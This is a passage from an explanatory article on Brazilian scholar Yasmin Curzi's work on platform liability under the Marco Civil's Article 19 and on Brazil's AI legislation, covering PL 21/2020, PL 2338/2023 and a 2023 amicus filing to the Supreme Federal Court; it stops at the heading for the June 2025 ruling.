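# Yasmin Curzi on Brazil's AI bill and platform regulation

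## Yasmin Curzi's career and the Brazilian laws she writes about

Yasmin Curzi de Mendonça, usually called Yasmin Curzi in the press, is a Brazilian lawyer and sociologist who teaches at FGV Direito Rio, the Rio de Janeiro law school of the Fundação Getulio Vargas. She studies how the law should treat online platforms and artificial intelligence, and pays particular attention to online abuse of women. Brazil has had a general internet law since 2014 and a general data protection law since 2018, and its Congress has been considering a general law on AI since 2023. Many of Curzi's arguments are proposals to change one of these measures or objections to other people's proposals.

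### Training and posts

Curzi holds bachelor's degrees in law and in social sciences from FGV in Rio and spent an exchange period at the Sorbonne during those studies, according to FGV Direito Rio's profile page, *Yasmin Curzi*. She then earned a master's from PUC-Rio, the city's Catholic university, and a doctorate in sociology from IESP-UERJ, the institute of social and political studies at the State University of Rio de Janeiro. Her thesis, *Violência de gênero online* (2023), examines what she calls "techno-silencing" and resistance to it on Brazilian social networks between 2010 and 2022.

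She has worked on technology at FGV since 2019, mainly at the law school's Center for Technology and Society (CTS-FGV). There she coordinated "Media and Democracy", a project that ran from 2023 to 2025 with European Union support. She also heads the school's Diversity and Inclusion Program, and coordinated a study group it ran with CTS-FGV on hate speech and on gender, racial and ethnic political violence online. Outside the university, she has been vice-president of the Rio bar association's commission on freedom of expression in the digital world, and a consultant to the German development agency GIZ and the anti-abuse organisations End Cyber Abuse and Chayn.

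From 2024 to 2026 Curzi was a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Virginia's Digital Technology for Democracy Lab, which brings together law, media studies, data science and other fields. The lab's *People* page now lists her as a research affiliate, along with other fellows whose terms have ended. It also lists her 2026 book on online gender-based violence and her coordinating role in a United Nations forum coalition on platform responsibility. The lab's *Yasmin Curzi* page connects her with ten online "Gender & Tech" sessions between April 2025 and May 2026, on subjects from data governance to political extremism. In these years she also wrote for a general audience, including an article in *The Conversation*, listed by the lab, on Elon Musk's dispute with a Brazilian judge. In it, she wrote that Brazil's attempt to balance free speech with platform regulation had become politicised.

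The dates of her FGV posts differ slightly between institutions. Bot Populi's *Yasmin Curzi*, a contributor's biography from her time in Virginia, lists her as coordinator of the diversity programme only in 2023–2024 and as working at CTS-FGV only until 2024. The lab's later page describes both posts in the present tense. Perhaps she paused them while abroad and resumed them afterwards. Neither account casts doubt on her professorship.

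On 9 February 2024, the presidency's security office appointed Curzi as a substitute member of Brazil's National Cybersecurity Committee, CNCiber. The committee has 24 seats, fifteen for government bodies and three each for scientific institutions, business and civil society. CyberBRICS's *Professor Luca Belli appointed member of the new Brazilian Cybersecurity Committee* reports that Belli, who coordinates CTS-FGV, took one of the scientific seats for three years, with Curzi as his substitute. The ordinance, the Diário Oficial da União's *Portaria nº 6, de 9 de fevereiro de 2024* (2024), confirms the pairing. The committee proposes changes to national cybersecurity policy and ways to improve training and international cooperation. None of the duties that CyberBRICS lists concerns AI law or platform liability, so the appointment shows Curzi's standing in Brazilian digital policy more than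 direct involvement in the rules she criticises.

### Texts with several signatures

Much of Curzi's work on AI and platform liability is jointly signed. The signatures on a court filing or paper are good evidence that everyone who signed accepted its position, but weak evidence of who first had an idea or who drafted which passage. A signatory may also have given way on a point that mattered more to a colleague. It is fairest to credit such a text to all its signatories, and to call a view Curzi's own only where she put it forward alone.

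Curzi wrote *Gender and Online Politics* (2024), a paper on political violence and gendered disinformation, with Fernanda de Souza Gomes, Giullia Marques Thomaz Ferreira and Hana Mesquita Amaral Ferreira. She is the sole author of *Algoritmos como instituições da violência de gênero online* (2026), which examines what international human rights law requires of companies and the Brazilian state when women suffer violence online. Her employer, FGV, has a standing rule that what its staff say in published articles and interviews represents their own opinions and not necessarily the institution's.

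### One post under Article 19

The Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 internet law, sets out users' rights and when online services are liable for what their users post. Article 19 set the liability rule for most content until June 2025, when the Supreme Federal Court (STF), Brazil's constitutional court, ruled the article partly unconstitutional.

Suppose that in 2018 someone falsely wrote on a social network that a dentist in Recife stole from her patients, and the dentist reported the post through the network's complaint form. Article 19 allowed the network to delete the post under its own terms of use or leave it up. If the network left it up, it owed her nothing for the harm, however obvious the falsehood and however often she complained, because a private complaint did not trigger liability under this rule.

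Article 19 let a person who had been lied about on a social network bring a claim about her honour or reputation in a small claims court. The judge could order removal before deciding the case if the evidence was strong and delay threatened serious damage. To find the author, she could also ask the judge to make the network hand over its access records, which the Marco Civil requires commercial services to keep for six months. The author was liable for the lie under ordinary civil law from the start, and Article 19 concerned only the network's liability.

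If the judge agreed with her, the order had to identify the offending material clearly enough for the network to find it, which usually meant giving its web address. An order to remove "everything that accuses the dentist of theft" would have been invalid. If other users had copied the accusation into their own posts, she generally had to identify those too.

If the network removes the post by the court's deadline, it pays no damages, even if the accusation stood for months and half her patients left. If it could have removed the post and did not, it becomes liable for the harm. Under Article 19, then, a company was liable only if it disobeyed a court. It did not matter what the company knew about the post beforehand, or whether its own systems had recommended the post to thousands of people.

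The article opens with its purpose, which was to secure freedom of expression and prevent censorship. A company that risks damages each time it rejects a complaint has good cause to delete whatever anyone complains about, including accurate reporting about powerful people, and a judge is better placed than a moderator to decide what is defamatory. The burden fell on people like the dentist, who had to find the time and often a lawyer while the post went on circulating. The later dispute over platform liability centres on whether that burden was justified.

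Different rules applied to two kinds of content. If the post had reproduced a photograph whose copyright the dentist held, Article 19 would not have shielded the network from her claim. The Marco Civil left copyright to a future statute and, until Congress passed one, to existing copyright law. A court could therefore examine the network's liability without asking whether it had first disobeyed an order.

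Article 21 covered intimate images. If somebody published, without her consent, private material showing the dentist nude or in a sexual act, she or her legal representative could notify the network directly. The notice had to identify the material and allow the network to check that the request came from the right person. The network then had to act diligently, within the technical limits of its service, or become secondarily liable, after the person who posted the material. Article 21 required no court order because the harm grows with every hour the material stays online, and because deciding whether she consented seldom requires weighing truth and public interest, as defamation does. A campaign of sexual insults against her that included no intimate image came under Article 19 and did require a court order.

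### The data protection law

The LGPD, Brazil's General Data Protection Law, governs what companies and public bodies may do with information about identifiable people. They need a legal ground for each use, such as consent, a contract or a legal duty, and they must keep to a stated purpose. People can ask to see the data held on them, have errors corrected and, in some cases, demand deletion. The key provision for AI is Article 20. If a fully automated system refuses someone credit, for example, that person can ask for a review and for clear information about the criteria, within the limits of trade secrecy. The law does not require a human to do the review. The ANPD, the national data protection authority, enforces the law and can fine a company up to 2 per cent of its revenue in Brazil, with a ceiling of 50 million reais per infringement. In a newspaper report summarised by the DTD Lab,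 Curzi argues that the ANPD could be more active in supervising companies whose tools create images of people without their consent.

### The long road of the AI bill

Brazil still has no general law covering harm that AI systems do without misusing personal data. Its first national measure on AI was the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Strategy (EBIA), a government plan that the science ministry adopted in April 2021. EBIA places no enforceable duties on companies. By then, the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, already had a bill of general principles, PL 21/2020, from the deputy Eduardo Bismarck. The Chamber passed it in September 2021 and sent it to the Senate.

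In 2022 a commission of jurists appointed by the Senate drafted an alternative to the text senators had received. In May 2023 the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, introduced PL 2338/2023. When the Senate agreed that August to set up a temporary committee on the competing proposals, RedeGN's *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil* noted that Pacheco's bill reflects the jurists' thinking.

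The committee took more than a year to approve a text, under pressure from several groups. Coalizão Direitos na Rede, an alliance of digital rights groups, called in its *Nota Técnica Projeto de Lei n° 2338/2023* (2023) for responsibility to begin with a system's design, and warned that AI would otherwise deepen structural discrimination. Business groups wanted the discussion to include self-regulation, and in September 2024 the committee held a hearing on it with speakers from a Washington technology industry council and Brazil's National Confederation of Industry. The committee postponed its decision in July 2024 and again on 3 December, then approved a text two days later, according to the Senado Federal's official record, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*.

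That text was a substitute by Senator Eduardo Gomes, the bill's rapporteur. He had accepted 27 of nearly 200 amendments in full and more than 50 in part. Brasil de Fato (2024) reported that the committee approved the substitute without a roll call after the parties had reached a deal, and described the bill as sorting AI systems by level of risk. The full Senate adopted the substitute on 10 December 2024. None of the 45 further amendments offered on the floor was adopted, and the record lists four senators as opposed.

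The same vote archived PL 21/2020 and six other bills. Curzi's co-written analysis of PL 21/2020 therefore concerns a bill that can no longer become law, although the choice it posed between general principles and binding duties remains open. The version of PL 2338/2023 that Pacheco introduced, the Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), proposed rules on "the use" of AI. By the time the bill reached the Chamber, its official summary also covered development and promotion. Comments on the bill need a date, because an objection to the 2023 wording may not apply to the text the Senate passed.

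Under the Constitution, a bill that starts in one house goes to the other for review, and the first house must consider any amendments. The Senate sent PL 2338/2023 to the Chamber on 17 March 2025. On 4 April, the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ordered the creation of a special committee (Câmara dos Deputados, *Ato da Presidência*, 2025). It had 34 members and 34 alternates, according to Congresso em Foco (2025). Luísa Canziani became chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro rapporteur. The committee scheduled public hearings for June to September 2025, with the report and committee vote to follow (Comissão Especial do PL 2338/2023, *Plano de Trabalho*, 2025).

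The report took much longer than that. Ribeiro was still writing it in June 2026, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*. That article and Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, both reported that Motta would not schedule a vote before talking to the Senate. His caution makes sense, since the Senate would have the final say on any changes the Chamber made. By mid-July, Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) noted that companies had no general AI law to follow but did face strict and immediate demands from the Superior Electoral Court (TSE), which makes and applies Brazil's election rules.

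On 1 October 2026 the bill was under discussion in the Chamber with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). It was still there on 5 November, when *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) described its plan to make AI developers pay rights holders. On 3 December Motta announced three weeks of intensive voting to clear pending business and pass the 2027 budget, according to *Motta anuncia esforço concentrado na Câmara para encerrar votações do ano* (Grandi, 2026). The AI bill may come up in those weeks, but as of 5 December 2026 no Chamber vote on it had been reported. The bill would remain active even if it missed the December session. The Chamber's rules archive many unfinished bills when a legislature ends, as this one does on 31 January 2027, but not bills that came from the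 Senate.

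## Her analysis of Brazil's AI strategy and AI bills

Curzi's fullest analysis of AI law predates PL 2338/2023. In *AI Regulation in Brazil*, Belli, Walter Gaspar and Curzi (2022) examined EBIA, the government's 2021 AI strategy, and PL 21/2020, the bill of general principles that the Senate later archived. The three, then researchers at CTS-FGV, welcomed Brazil's decision to regulate AI but found the effort unstructured and short of resources. The journal *Computer Law & Security Review* published the paper in 2023.

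They used "risk" mainly to mean harm to people's rights through misuse of personal data, bias and discrimination. They cited facial recognition as especially prone to bias, and named health, transport and the military as fields where sophisticated AI needs closer assessment. Their argument does not involve the possibility that advanced AI might escape human control.

### The Collingridge dilemma

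A government that regulates a new technology early can still steer it, but has little idea what it will do and may misjudge it. If the government waits until the effects are clear, businesses and public services will already depend on the technology, and changing it will be expensive. This is called the Collingridge dilemma, after the British scholar David Collingridge.

Belli and colleagues accused Brazil of an "anti-Collingridge logic" because policymakers had made little effort to understand AI and then proposed rules too weak to shape it. Uncertainty about AI could justify a light law like PL 21/2020, but only if the government uses the time to learn. Belli and colleagues called a light touch understandable but found little sign that the government had done so.

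### The strategy and its consultation

The science ministry consulted the public on a draft of EBIA between December 2019 and March 2020. The consultation covered nine themes, from workforce training to public security, and drew 908 contributions on the government's website and 12 sent directly. The final strategy listed 73 actions, but most of them had no one responsible for carrying them out. It also lacked clear measures of success, a precise timetable and a budget.

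Curzi and Gaspar had made much of this argument in May 2021, weeks after the strategy came out, in *Artificial Intelligence in Brazil still needs a strategy*. They compared EBIA to a letter of intent. One of its "actions" was to stimulate transparency and promote respect for human rights, an aim that can never be marked as complete. Contributors to the consultation had been more specific. Brasscom, a technology industry association, had cited a Singaporean framework that turns principles into working practices, and the research group Data Privacy Brasil had cited detailed measures in the 2018 Toronto Declaration.

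Their best evidence that EBIA fell short was that the government's earlier plans had met a higher standard. Brazil's digital transformation strategy had measurable targets for each of its nine themes, and the decree establishing the national plan for connected devices had set up a body to run it.

The evidence that the ministry disregarded the consultation is weaker. Neither text tracks how many of the 908 contributions the ministry adopted, and officials may have read a suggestion and rejected it for good reason. The comparison does show that useful detail was available and that little of it reached the final document.

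Gaspar and Curzi de Mendonça criticized EBIA more sharply on policing. EBIA cited a study of facial recognition by the Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank. According to them, the study found that these systems had gathered detailed data on individuals before Brazil had a data protection law, and that video surveillance did little to reduce crime. EBIA made neither finding clear. It acknowledged the danger of discrimination but still endorsed the technology, and left the safeguards to "regulatory bodies" that it did not name.

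### The governance committee

The ministry later created a committee to carry out the strategy, which partly answered the complaint that nobody was in charge. The committee first met in May 2021 and had held five closed meetings by the time the paper was finished. Its members included "invited institutions", but the ministry never explained how it chose them. Belli and colleagues wrote to the contact address in the record of the first meeting, asking to attend, but received no reply.

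They used the attendance lists to work out whose interests the participants represented. They needed a new classification because Brazilian industry confederations are legally non-profits and are usually counted in the "third sector" alongside human rights groups. At the first meeting, 34 people (42 per cent) came from government and 20 (about 25 per cent) from business associations. Counting each institution once gave shares of 35 and 26 per cent. Business associations also outnumbered both academia and independent civil society at the later meetings studied. The ANPD, the data protection authority, did not attend until the fourth meeting.

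A working group on legislation and ethics might have been a good place to discuss the AI bills before Congress. Its members included Facebook, Microsoft, IBM and the watchdog Transparência Brasil, but not the ANPD. By December 2021 it had met twice and produced nothing concrete.

Attendance is a rough guide to influence, because one well-prepared academic may sway a meeting more than ten lobbyists. The authors claimed only that the imbalance might distort the committee's view of AI. The secrecy is harder to excuse, since it prevented outsiders from finding out whether it did.

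### What PL 21/2020 would have done

PL 21/2020 had ten articles when it reached the Senate, while the European Commission's proposed AI Act had 85. A short bill can work, but this one applied the same general principles to everyone who developed or used AI. Belli and colleagues thought this could burden small firms with needless duties while leaving hospitals or armies without the closer risk assessment they needed.

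They also found conflicts with the LGPD, which prohibits processing personal data for unlawful or abusive discriminatory purposes. PL 21/2020 defined non-discrimination as a duty to "mitigate the possibility" of such use, so a company could have argued that it complied by making discrimination less likely. The bill also required transparency about a system's general criteria only in cases of potentially considerable risk to fundamental rights, while the LGPD's right to information about automated decisions has no such limit. A court might have reconciled the texts by applying the LGPD wherever personal data was involved, but only after someone had sued.

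The bill's general rule on compensation required proof of fault. An injured person would have had to discover that an AI system was involved, work out who had made the mistake and show that the mistake caused the harm. The authors compared this to the Roman-law *probatio diabolica*, a demand for impossible proof. They wanted different liability rules depending on the system's use, risk and autonomy, each company's role and the user's vulnerability.

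This objection was weaker by the time the paper appeared. After criticism at public hearings, deputies had added liability without fault for consumer relations and for bodies providing public services. The paper mentions the change, but its introduction still lists consumer law among the bill's conflicts. People outside those categories, such as a job applicant rejected by a private employer's software, would still have faced the problem of proof.

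Another bill, PL 5.051/2019, would have subordinated all automated decisions to human ones and made the human supervisor liable for any damage. The authors considered this needlessly burdensome, since many automated decisions carry little risk.

### A regulator able to license AI

PL 21/2020 created no AI regulator and left regulation to existing agencies. Belli and colleagues doubted that this would succeed because Brazil had struggled to apply the LGPD. The law required companies to explain automated decisions clearly, but the ANPD had not told them how to explain a decision that depended on a vast number of variables. The authority had only recently grown from 36 staff to 72, most of them on loan from other bodies. Employees informally estimated that two or three staff had a technical background. These figures show that a law can exceed its regulator's capacity to enforce it, but they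 date from 2022 and don't establish what the ANPD could manage now.

CTS-FGV had already proposed an alternative in its response to the EBIA consultation, set out in a 2020 policy paper that Curzi signed with Ivar Hartmann and others. They called for a specialised and independent body "capable of reviewing and licensing algorithmic decision systems". It would decide what audits and technical standards each type of system needed, which decisions required a fuller explanation or human review, and where to forbid automated decisions. In doing so, it would weigh the danger to rights and the system's "intrinsic opacity", or how hard its workings are to explain.

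A licence shifts the burden of proof. The company has to satisfy the regulator before anyone is hurt, so the victim doesn't have to reconstruct the fault afterwards. But licensing causes delay, and an agency with three technical staff would soon have a long queue. A licensing system therefore needs a way to separate the few systems that deserve scrutiny from the rest.

The draft EU AI Act offered one, which the authors described as a model worth learning from. It sorted uses of AI into four levels:

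- Unacceptable risk, which the law would forbid. Social scoring by governments is an example.
- High risk, such as software that selects job applicants, which would carry heavy duties before and after sale.
- Limited risk, such as chatbots, which would mainly have to disclose that they are machines.
- Minimal risk, such as spam filters, which would carry no new duties.

### A hiring system under PL 2338/2023

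Published commentary by Curzi on PL 2338/2023 is hard to find, although she may have discussed the bill in lectures, hearings or interviews. Her criticism of PL 21/2020 cannot be read as criticism of the later bill, which differs on many of the points that she and her co-authors attacked.

Zanatta and Rielli (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, described in detail the contents of the committee text that the full Senate later adopted. They write for Data Privacy Brasil, which contributed to the original draft and campaigned for the bill, so their enthusiasm needs some discounting.

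Suppose a supermarket chain buys software to rank job applicants, and the software marks down anyone with a long gap in employment. A woman who spent three years caring for a child applies to be a cashier and never gets an interview.

The bill bans uses of excessive risk, such as autonomous weapons and software that predicts from someone's personality or past behaviour whether they will commit a crime. High-risk uses are legal, and include software that recruits staff, helps to diagnose patients or decides who receives welfare benefits. Regulators can add to the high-risk list. All other uses carry lighter duties.

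Because the system is high-risk, the company that puts it into circulation must carry out an algorithmic impact assessment. It may choose its method but must examine the risks and benefits to fundamental rights, the measures it will take against harm and how well those measures work. The software developer's and the supermarket's shares of the responsibility depend on the part each plays. A competent assessor would notice that a penalty for career gaps falls mostly on women. Under the bill, an apparently neutral criterion is indirect discrimination if it puts a group at a disadvantage and is abusive or unlawful.

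The applicant is entitled to know that she is dealing with an AI system, whatever its level of risk. Because this one is high-risk, she can also demand a free explanation in plain language, contest the result and ask for human review. An explanation would ease the problem of proof, because she could learn before deciding whether to sue that the gap had counted against her. But the company can withhold some details as trade secrets, and her right to human review depends partly on the state of the technology.

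Enforcement falls to a national system of regulators supervised by the ANPD, according to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024). Senators had abandoned a single central authority that summer, and business groups had pressed to give a role to agencies they already knew, such as the Central Bank and the health regulator. No specialist agency obviously covers hiring by supermarkets, so this case would probably go to the ANPD.

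Rodrigo Pacheco's original bill would have protected the applicant better in some ways. Senado Federal's 2023 text required a preliminary risk assessment of every system before sale or use, whereas the version senators passed only encourages one. It also gave a company fifteen days to explain a decision, with one extension, while the passed version leaves the deadline to the regulators. Credit scoring was on the 2023 high-risk list but is missing from the 2024 list that Zanatta and Rielli give. They also report that, at the request of the National Confederation of Industry, the rapporteur removed a provision for workers to take part in impact assessments.

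Other changes made the bill stricter. Pacheco's version classed software that predicts reoffending as high-risk, and the Senate moved it to the list of prohibited uses.

### The Senate text and the paper's demands

Belli and colleagues finished their paper before PL 2338/2023 existed, so the comparison that follows is not theirs.

The Senate text does best on their complaint about uniform rules, because it matches duties to risk and, at least for impact assessments, to each company's role. It also resolves the two conflicts with the LGPD by giving everyone affected by AI a right to non-discrimination and keeping the data protection law's rights in force at every level of risk. Loan applicants would therefore keep their right to a review even if credit scoring stays off the high-risk list.

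The record on public participation is mixed. Belli and colleagues praised the Senate's commission of jurists for consulting widely, but noted criticism that all its members were lawyers and none was black. Artists, unions and industry then fought publicly over the text, and senators had far more information than EBIA's drafters appear to have used. But workers lost their place in the impact assessments, where their knowledge of a hiring or scheduling system would have been most useful.

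The bill departs most from CTS-FGV's proposal on the regulator. The supermarket's supplier would assess its own product, whereas under the 2020 plan a specialised body could have refused it a licence. Self-assessment is cheaper and avoids the wait for a licence, but it works only if someone competent checks enough of the results. The ANPD's capacity therefore matters even more than it did in 2022. By May 2026 the government had sent Congress a separate bill to create the national system of regulators, according to Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026). This is probably because, under the Constitution, only the president can propose bills that create federal agencies or change their duties. If Congress passed the main bill's duties without the second bill, Brazil could repeat the mistake that Curzi and Gaspar found in EBIA and leave nobody clearly responsible for important tasks.

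The Senate text is also weak on facial recognition. It forbids real-time identification in public places but makes exceptions for criminal investigations with a judge's permission, finding missing people, serious crimes in progress and recapturing fugitives. The 2023 version required both a specific federal law and a judge's authorisation, and it had fewer exceptions. Gaspar and Curzi's worries about EBIA are a reason to prefer the earlier wording.

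### The argument over the European model

The bill draws heavily on the EU AI Act. Its prohibited and high-risk categories resemble the Act's, and several of the examples are nearly the same. People disagree about whether that is a weakness.

Laura Schertel Mendes, who was rapporteur of the commission of jurists, and Beatriz Kira argue that Brazil is developing its own approach to AI regulation. In *The road to regulation of artificial intelligence*, they say Brazil needs a law because it is one of the world's most unequal societies and is adopting AI quickly, and the harm falls hardest on people who are already worst off. They write that 90 per cent of the people arrested in Brazil through facial recognition in 2019 were black. That figure may partly reflect where police put the cameras and whom they were already looking for, so it doesn't prove that the software misidentified black faces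 more often. In either case, the technology added to an existing injustice, as Mendes and Kira argue.

The bill's wording gives them some support, since it borrows its definition of indirect discrimination from anti-discrimination law and grants basic rights even when a system is low-risk. The Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Brazil* (2023), which introduces an interview with the commission member Mariana Valente, suggests that Brazil's effort could inspire more creative and rights-based regulation elsewhere. Mendes and Valente were both defending a project they had worked on, but anyone can check the provisions in the bill.

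Others want a sharper break from the European approach. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Brazil*, Figueira, Garrote and Zanatta (2024) draw on social theory and "epistemologies of the south", or ways of understanding the world from formerly colonised societies. Coalizão Direitos na Rede's warning about structural discrimination also covered racist and colonial perspectives. On this view, legislators who start with a European list of dangerous uses may overlook harms that are common in Brazil but rare in Europe. The idea is difficult to turn into rules that a regulator can apply, and the bill's ban on indirect discrimination probably comes closest.

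Industry has the opposite complaint, that Brazil has gone further than Europe. Tech Policy Press' *Brazil's AI Law Faces Uncertain Future as Big Tech Warms to Trump* reports that the Rio think tank ITS counted 56 obligations in the November 2024 draft. More than half applied equally to the companies that supply, distribute and use a system, whereas most of the EU's obligations fall only on developers. The count doesn't measure how much work the obligations require, since one impact assessment may take more work than ten notices. But if a small distributor has the same duties as the developer, the bill has kept part of the defect that Belli and colleagues found in PL 21/2020.

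The bill departs furthest from foreign models on copyright. The Rio Times' *Brazil A.I. Copyright Law Could Deter Investment, Critics Warn* describes its compulsory payment for works used to train commercial AI as stricter than the rules in the EU, Japan or the United States. Technology companies say they could train their models abroad, which would undercut 23 billion reais of planned government investment in AI. Creators reply that unless payment is enforceable, companies will keep profiting from their work for free.

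Bioni, Mendes and Almeida (2025) call the prediction that regulation will kill innovation a fallacy, and argue that the bill would encourage responsible innovation. Jornal Empresas & Negócios published a warning that the current text could destroy the predictability it is supposed to provide. Both sides are predicting the bill's effects, which depend heavily on rules that regulators have not yet written, including rules on when companies must hand over their impact assessments.

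Belli and colleagues had a more practical worry about foreign models. They supported learning from Europe and recommended studying American, Chinese and British measures too. But companies were still waiting for guidance on how to comply with the LGPD, Brazil's data protection law, despite its strong European roots and dedicated authority.

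## Her case for platform liability that grows with risk

On 25 April 2023 Curzi and five colleagues asked the STF to change how Brazilian courts read Article 19, the rule that ties platform liability to court orders. They wrote for ABCID, an association of digital inclusion centres. The court had admitted ABCID as an *amicus curiae*, which may advise the judges without being a party to the case. The other signatories were Luca Belli, Nicolo Zingales, Walter Gaspar, Daniel Dias and André Mendes.

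The signatories were writing for a client, but they probably believed what they wrote, since all of them except Mendes later returned to the subject under their own names. The subtitle of *Platforms in the Brazilian civil rights framework for the internet* (Dias, Belli and colleagues, 2025) includes the need for "progressive risk-based liability". The signatories were also familiar with Article 19, as CTS-FGV had worked with the Ministry of Justice on the first draft of the Marco Civil. ABCID argued that lawmakers had struck a fair balance in 2014 for the internet they knew, but that the largest platforms had since outgrown the rule.

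### Recommendation and the lost exemption

A post can reach someone on a social network in three ways. She may follow its author, another user may share it, or the platform may group her with people of similar interests and recommend it. Early social networks mostly showed the newest posts first. Facebook began ranking them by "likes" in 2009, and later factored in how long people looked at a post and how emotionally they reacted.

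ABCID illustrated the effect with an example from the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci. During the 2014 protests in Ferguson, Missouri, her default Facebook feed promoted the Ice Bucket Challenge, a charity stunt, and she saw posts about the protests only after switching to chronological order. ABCID also cited psychological research on outrage. If outrageous posts draw more reactions, and the system recommends posts that do, a company can promote harmful material that nobody there chose. This is good evidence of a risk, but it doesn't show how often platforms recommend unlawful posts in Brazil, and many outrageous posts are lawful.

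The legal argument depends on a phrase in Article 19, which protects a company from liability for damage caused by "content generated by third parties". ABCID argued that a platform which helps to create, organise or make money from unlawful content itself contributes to the damage and should lose this protection. The platform could remain a mere intermediary if it told users what its recommendation system was for and gave them real control over how it profiled them, but otherwise ABCID considered it a "co-author".

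Foreign courts had taken some steps in this direction. In *Delfi v. Estonia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights accepted an order that a news portal pay 320 euros over readers' defamatory comments. The portal had sought comments for commercial gain, and its filter had missed obvious hate speech. A year later the same court ruled in favour of a Hungarian site because the comments had done little harm and the site had moderated them adequately. Both cases concerned comment sections. A Milan court came closer to ABCID's point when it held that a provider stops being passive if it selects, ranks and promotes content as part of its business.

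Large social networks rank almost everything, so if organising content is enough to lose the exemption, a network with an opaque feed would lose it for nearly every unlawful post. A hobby forum that sorts messages by popularity might lose it too. A graded system would then have few distinctions left to make. A narrower test, such as whether the company promoted or profited from the particular post, would be easier to apply, but ABCID did not propose that test.

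### Systemic risk and free access to a few apps

ABCID borrowed its idea of systemic risk from banking. Financial regulators can't predict exactly what damage the next crisis will do, but they know that crises recur, so they place extra duties on institutions whose failure would spread. The signatories proposed judging platforms by three similar criteria.

The size of the user base matters because a post can reach millions of people before anyone reviews it. Interconnection matters because advertisers, other services and networks of fake accounts all operate through the same platform, and each can exploit a weakness in it. Users and businesses depend on a platform if they couldn't realistically go elsewhere. ABCID's example was WhatsApp's 2021 change to its privacy terms, which left users worse off but which most accepted because they had no real substitute.

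Many Brazilians are especially dependent on certain platforms because of zero rating, which lets mobile customers use some apps without spending their data allowance. For example, a woman in Recife who runs out of data can still read a rumour about a vaccine on WhatsApp, but she can't open a newspaper's website to check it. Zero rating therefore attracts more users to the favoured platforms and makes it harder for them to leave.

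ABCID reported that about 85 per cent of internet users in Brazil's lower income brackets had such plans. Later, citing the same survey, it said that 85 per cent of all connected Brazilians have low incomes. These are different quantities, and one of them may be an error, but the argument depends only on the first.

Courts should expect more diligence from platforms that pose greater systemic risk. Brazil already had a precedent in data protection, where the ANPD had eased the rules for small organisations in 2022. But ABCID did not specify how many users should trigger heavier duties, because it considered that a political choice best left to parliaments. Until Congress made that choice, judges would have to weigh the three criteria case by case, and a medium-sized company could not be sure of its legal duties.

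### The rule ABCID requested

ABCID asked the court to keep Article 19 but limit its protection to companies that took due care, according to their size and capacity. Every provider would have to offer a complaint channel, handle complaints with a minimum of diligence, and give users timely information to defend their rights. Large providers would also have to moderate adequately where systemic risk arose, or face liability.

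The network could no longer ignore a complaint from the dentist falsely accused of theft. It would have to examine the complaint and respond proportionately, such as by labelling the post, no longer recommending it or removing it. If the network did nothing, she could seek damages without first winning a removal order. A small local forum would also have to answer her, but it wouldn't need a team of specialists.

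ABCID's main practical complaint about the old rule was delay. It cited a study, presented in 2022, in which cases took nine months on average to reach a first judgment and up to twelve more on appeal. At that pace, if the dentist had sued in January 2023, she would have had a first judgment in October and, if an appeal took the full twelve months, a final decision in October 2024, 21 months after she sued.

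The figures come from the federal small-claims courts, which mostly hear claims against federal bodies. Her case would normally go to a state court, which may be faster or slower. The total applies only if she doesn't get an interim order, as ABCID acknowledged. Article 19 was partly an attempt to speed up such cases. A speaker at the STF's public hearing in March 2023, recorded in ITS Rio's *Vozes da Regulação* (2023), recalled that some earlier lawsuits were frivolous attempts to win money. The article was meant to slow the growth in claims and make requests more specific. Allowing damages without a prior order could send more cases to the same slow courts.

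Anderson Schreiber, a Brazilian legal scholar, had proposed a simpler fix, which was to extend Article 21's notice rule from intimate images to every violation of personality rights, including honour, image and privacy. ABCID agreed that it made no sense to protect sexual privacy better than other kinds of privacy, but argued that the proposal was too narrow. It left platforms to choose between deleting content and doing nothing, although they already used milder measures. It also covered only personality rights. A false message telling voters that polling day has moved, for example, violates no individual's personality rights, so there would be no victim to send the notice.

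### The case for leaving Article 19 alone

ABCID replied that there was only weak evidence for a "chilling effect" in which liability leads companies to delete too much. It cited two American law professors, Leslie Kendrick and Mary Anne Franks, who also say the evidence is weak. It added that abuse silences people too. In Norwegian surveys of about 50,000 social media users, women who had been attacked online were more likely to stop voicing opinions there.

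The first reply is hard to reconcile with another passage in the same filing, where ABCID accepted that Article 19 promotes free expression by discouraging hasty deletion. Its stronger reply is that a company unsure about a post can label it or stop recommending it. But an author may never find out that a post has been hidden from most readers.

Another objection is that companies would be doing the work of judges. ABCID responded by citing Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which required social networks with more than two million registered users in Germany to remove unlawful posts. ABCID relied on Martin Eifert, a law professor who later joined Germany's Constitutional Court. He argued that a company that makes it easy to spread unlawful content can fairly be required to decide first whether to remove it. Courts could still review its decisions, and the duty applied only to large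 companies. ABCID added that such companies could hire experts and build detection tools, and would probably screen posts faster than Brazil's judiciary.

This is a sound defence of letting companies decide first, but it gives little evidence of how well they decide. ABCID offered no figures on wrongful removals under the German law. Court review also helps only people who sue. If a network wrongly deletes a patient's truthful warning about a dentist, the patient faces the expense and delay of going to court, which ABCID considered too heavy a burden for the dentist.

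Whether a court should make these changes at all is also open to question. ABCID asked for an "interpretation in conformity with the Constitution", in which judges uphold a law by choosing a reading that respects constitutional rights. That works reasonably well for a platform's active role, because "content generated by third parties" can be read to exclude content the platform helped to produce. It works less well for complaint channels and duties that vary with size, which the article doesn't mention. The signatories accepted that Congress should build the wider system, and asked the court for a first part of it.

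### The ruling of June 2025

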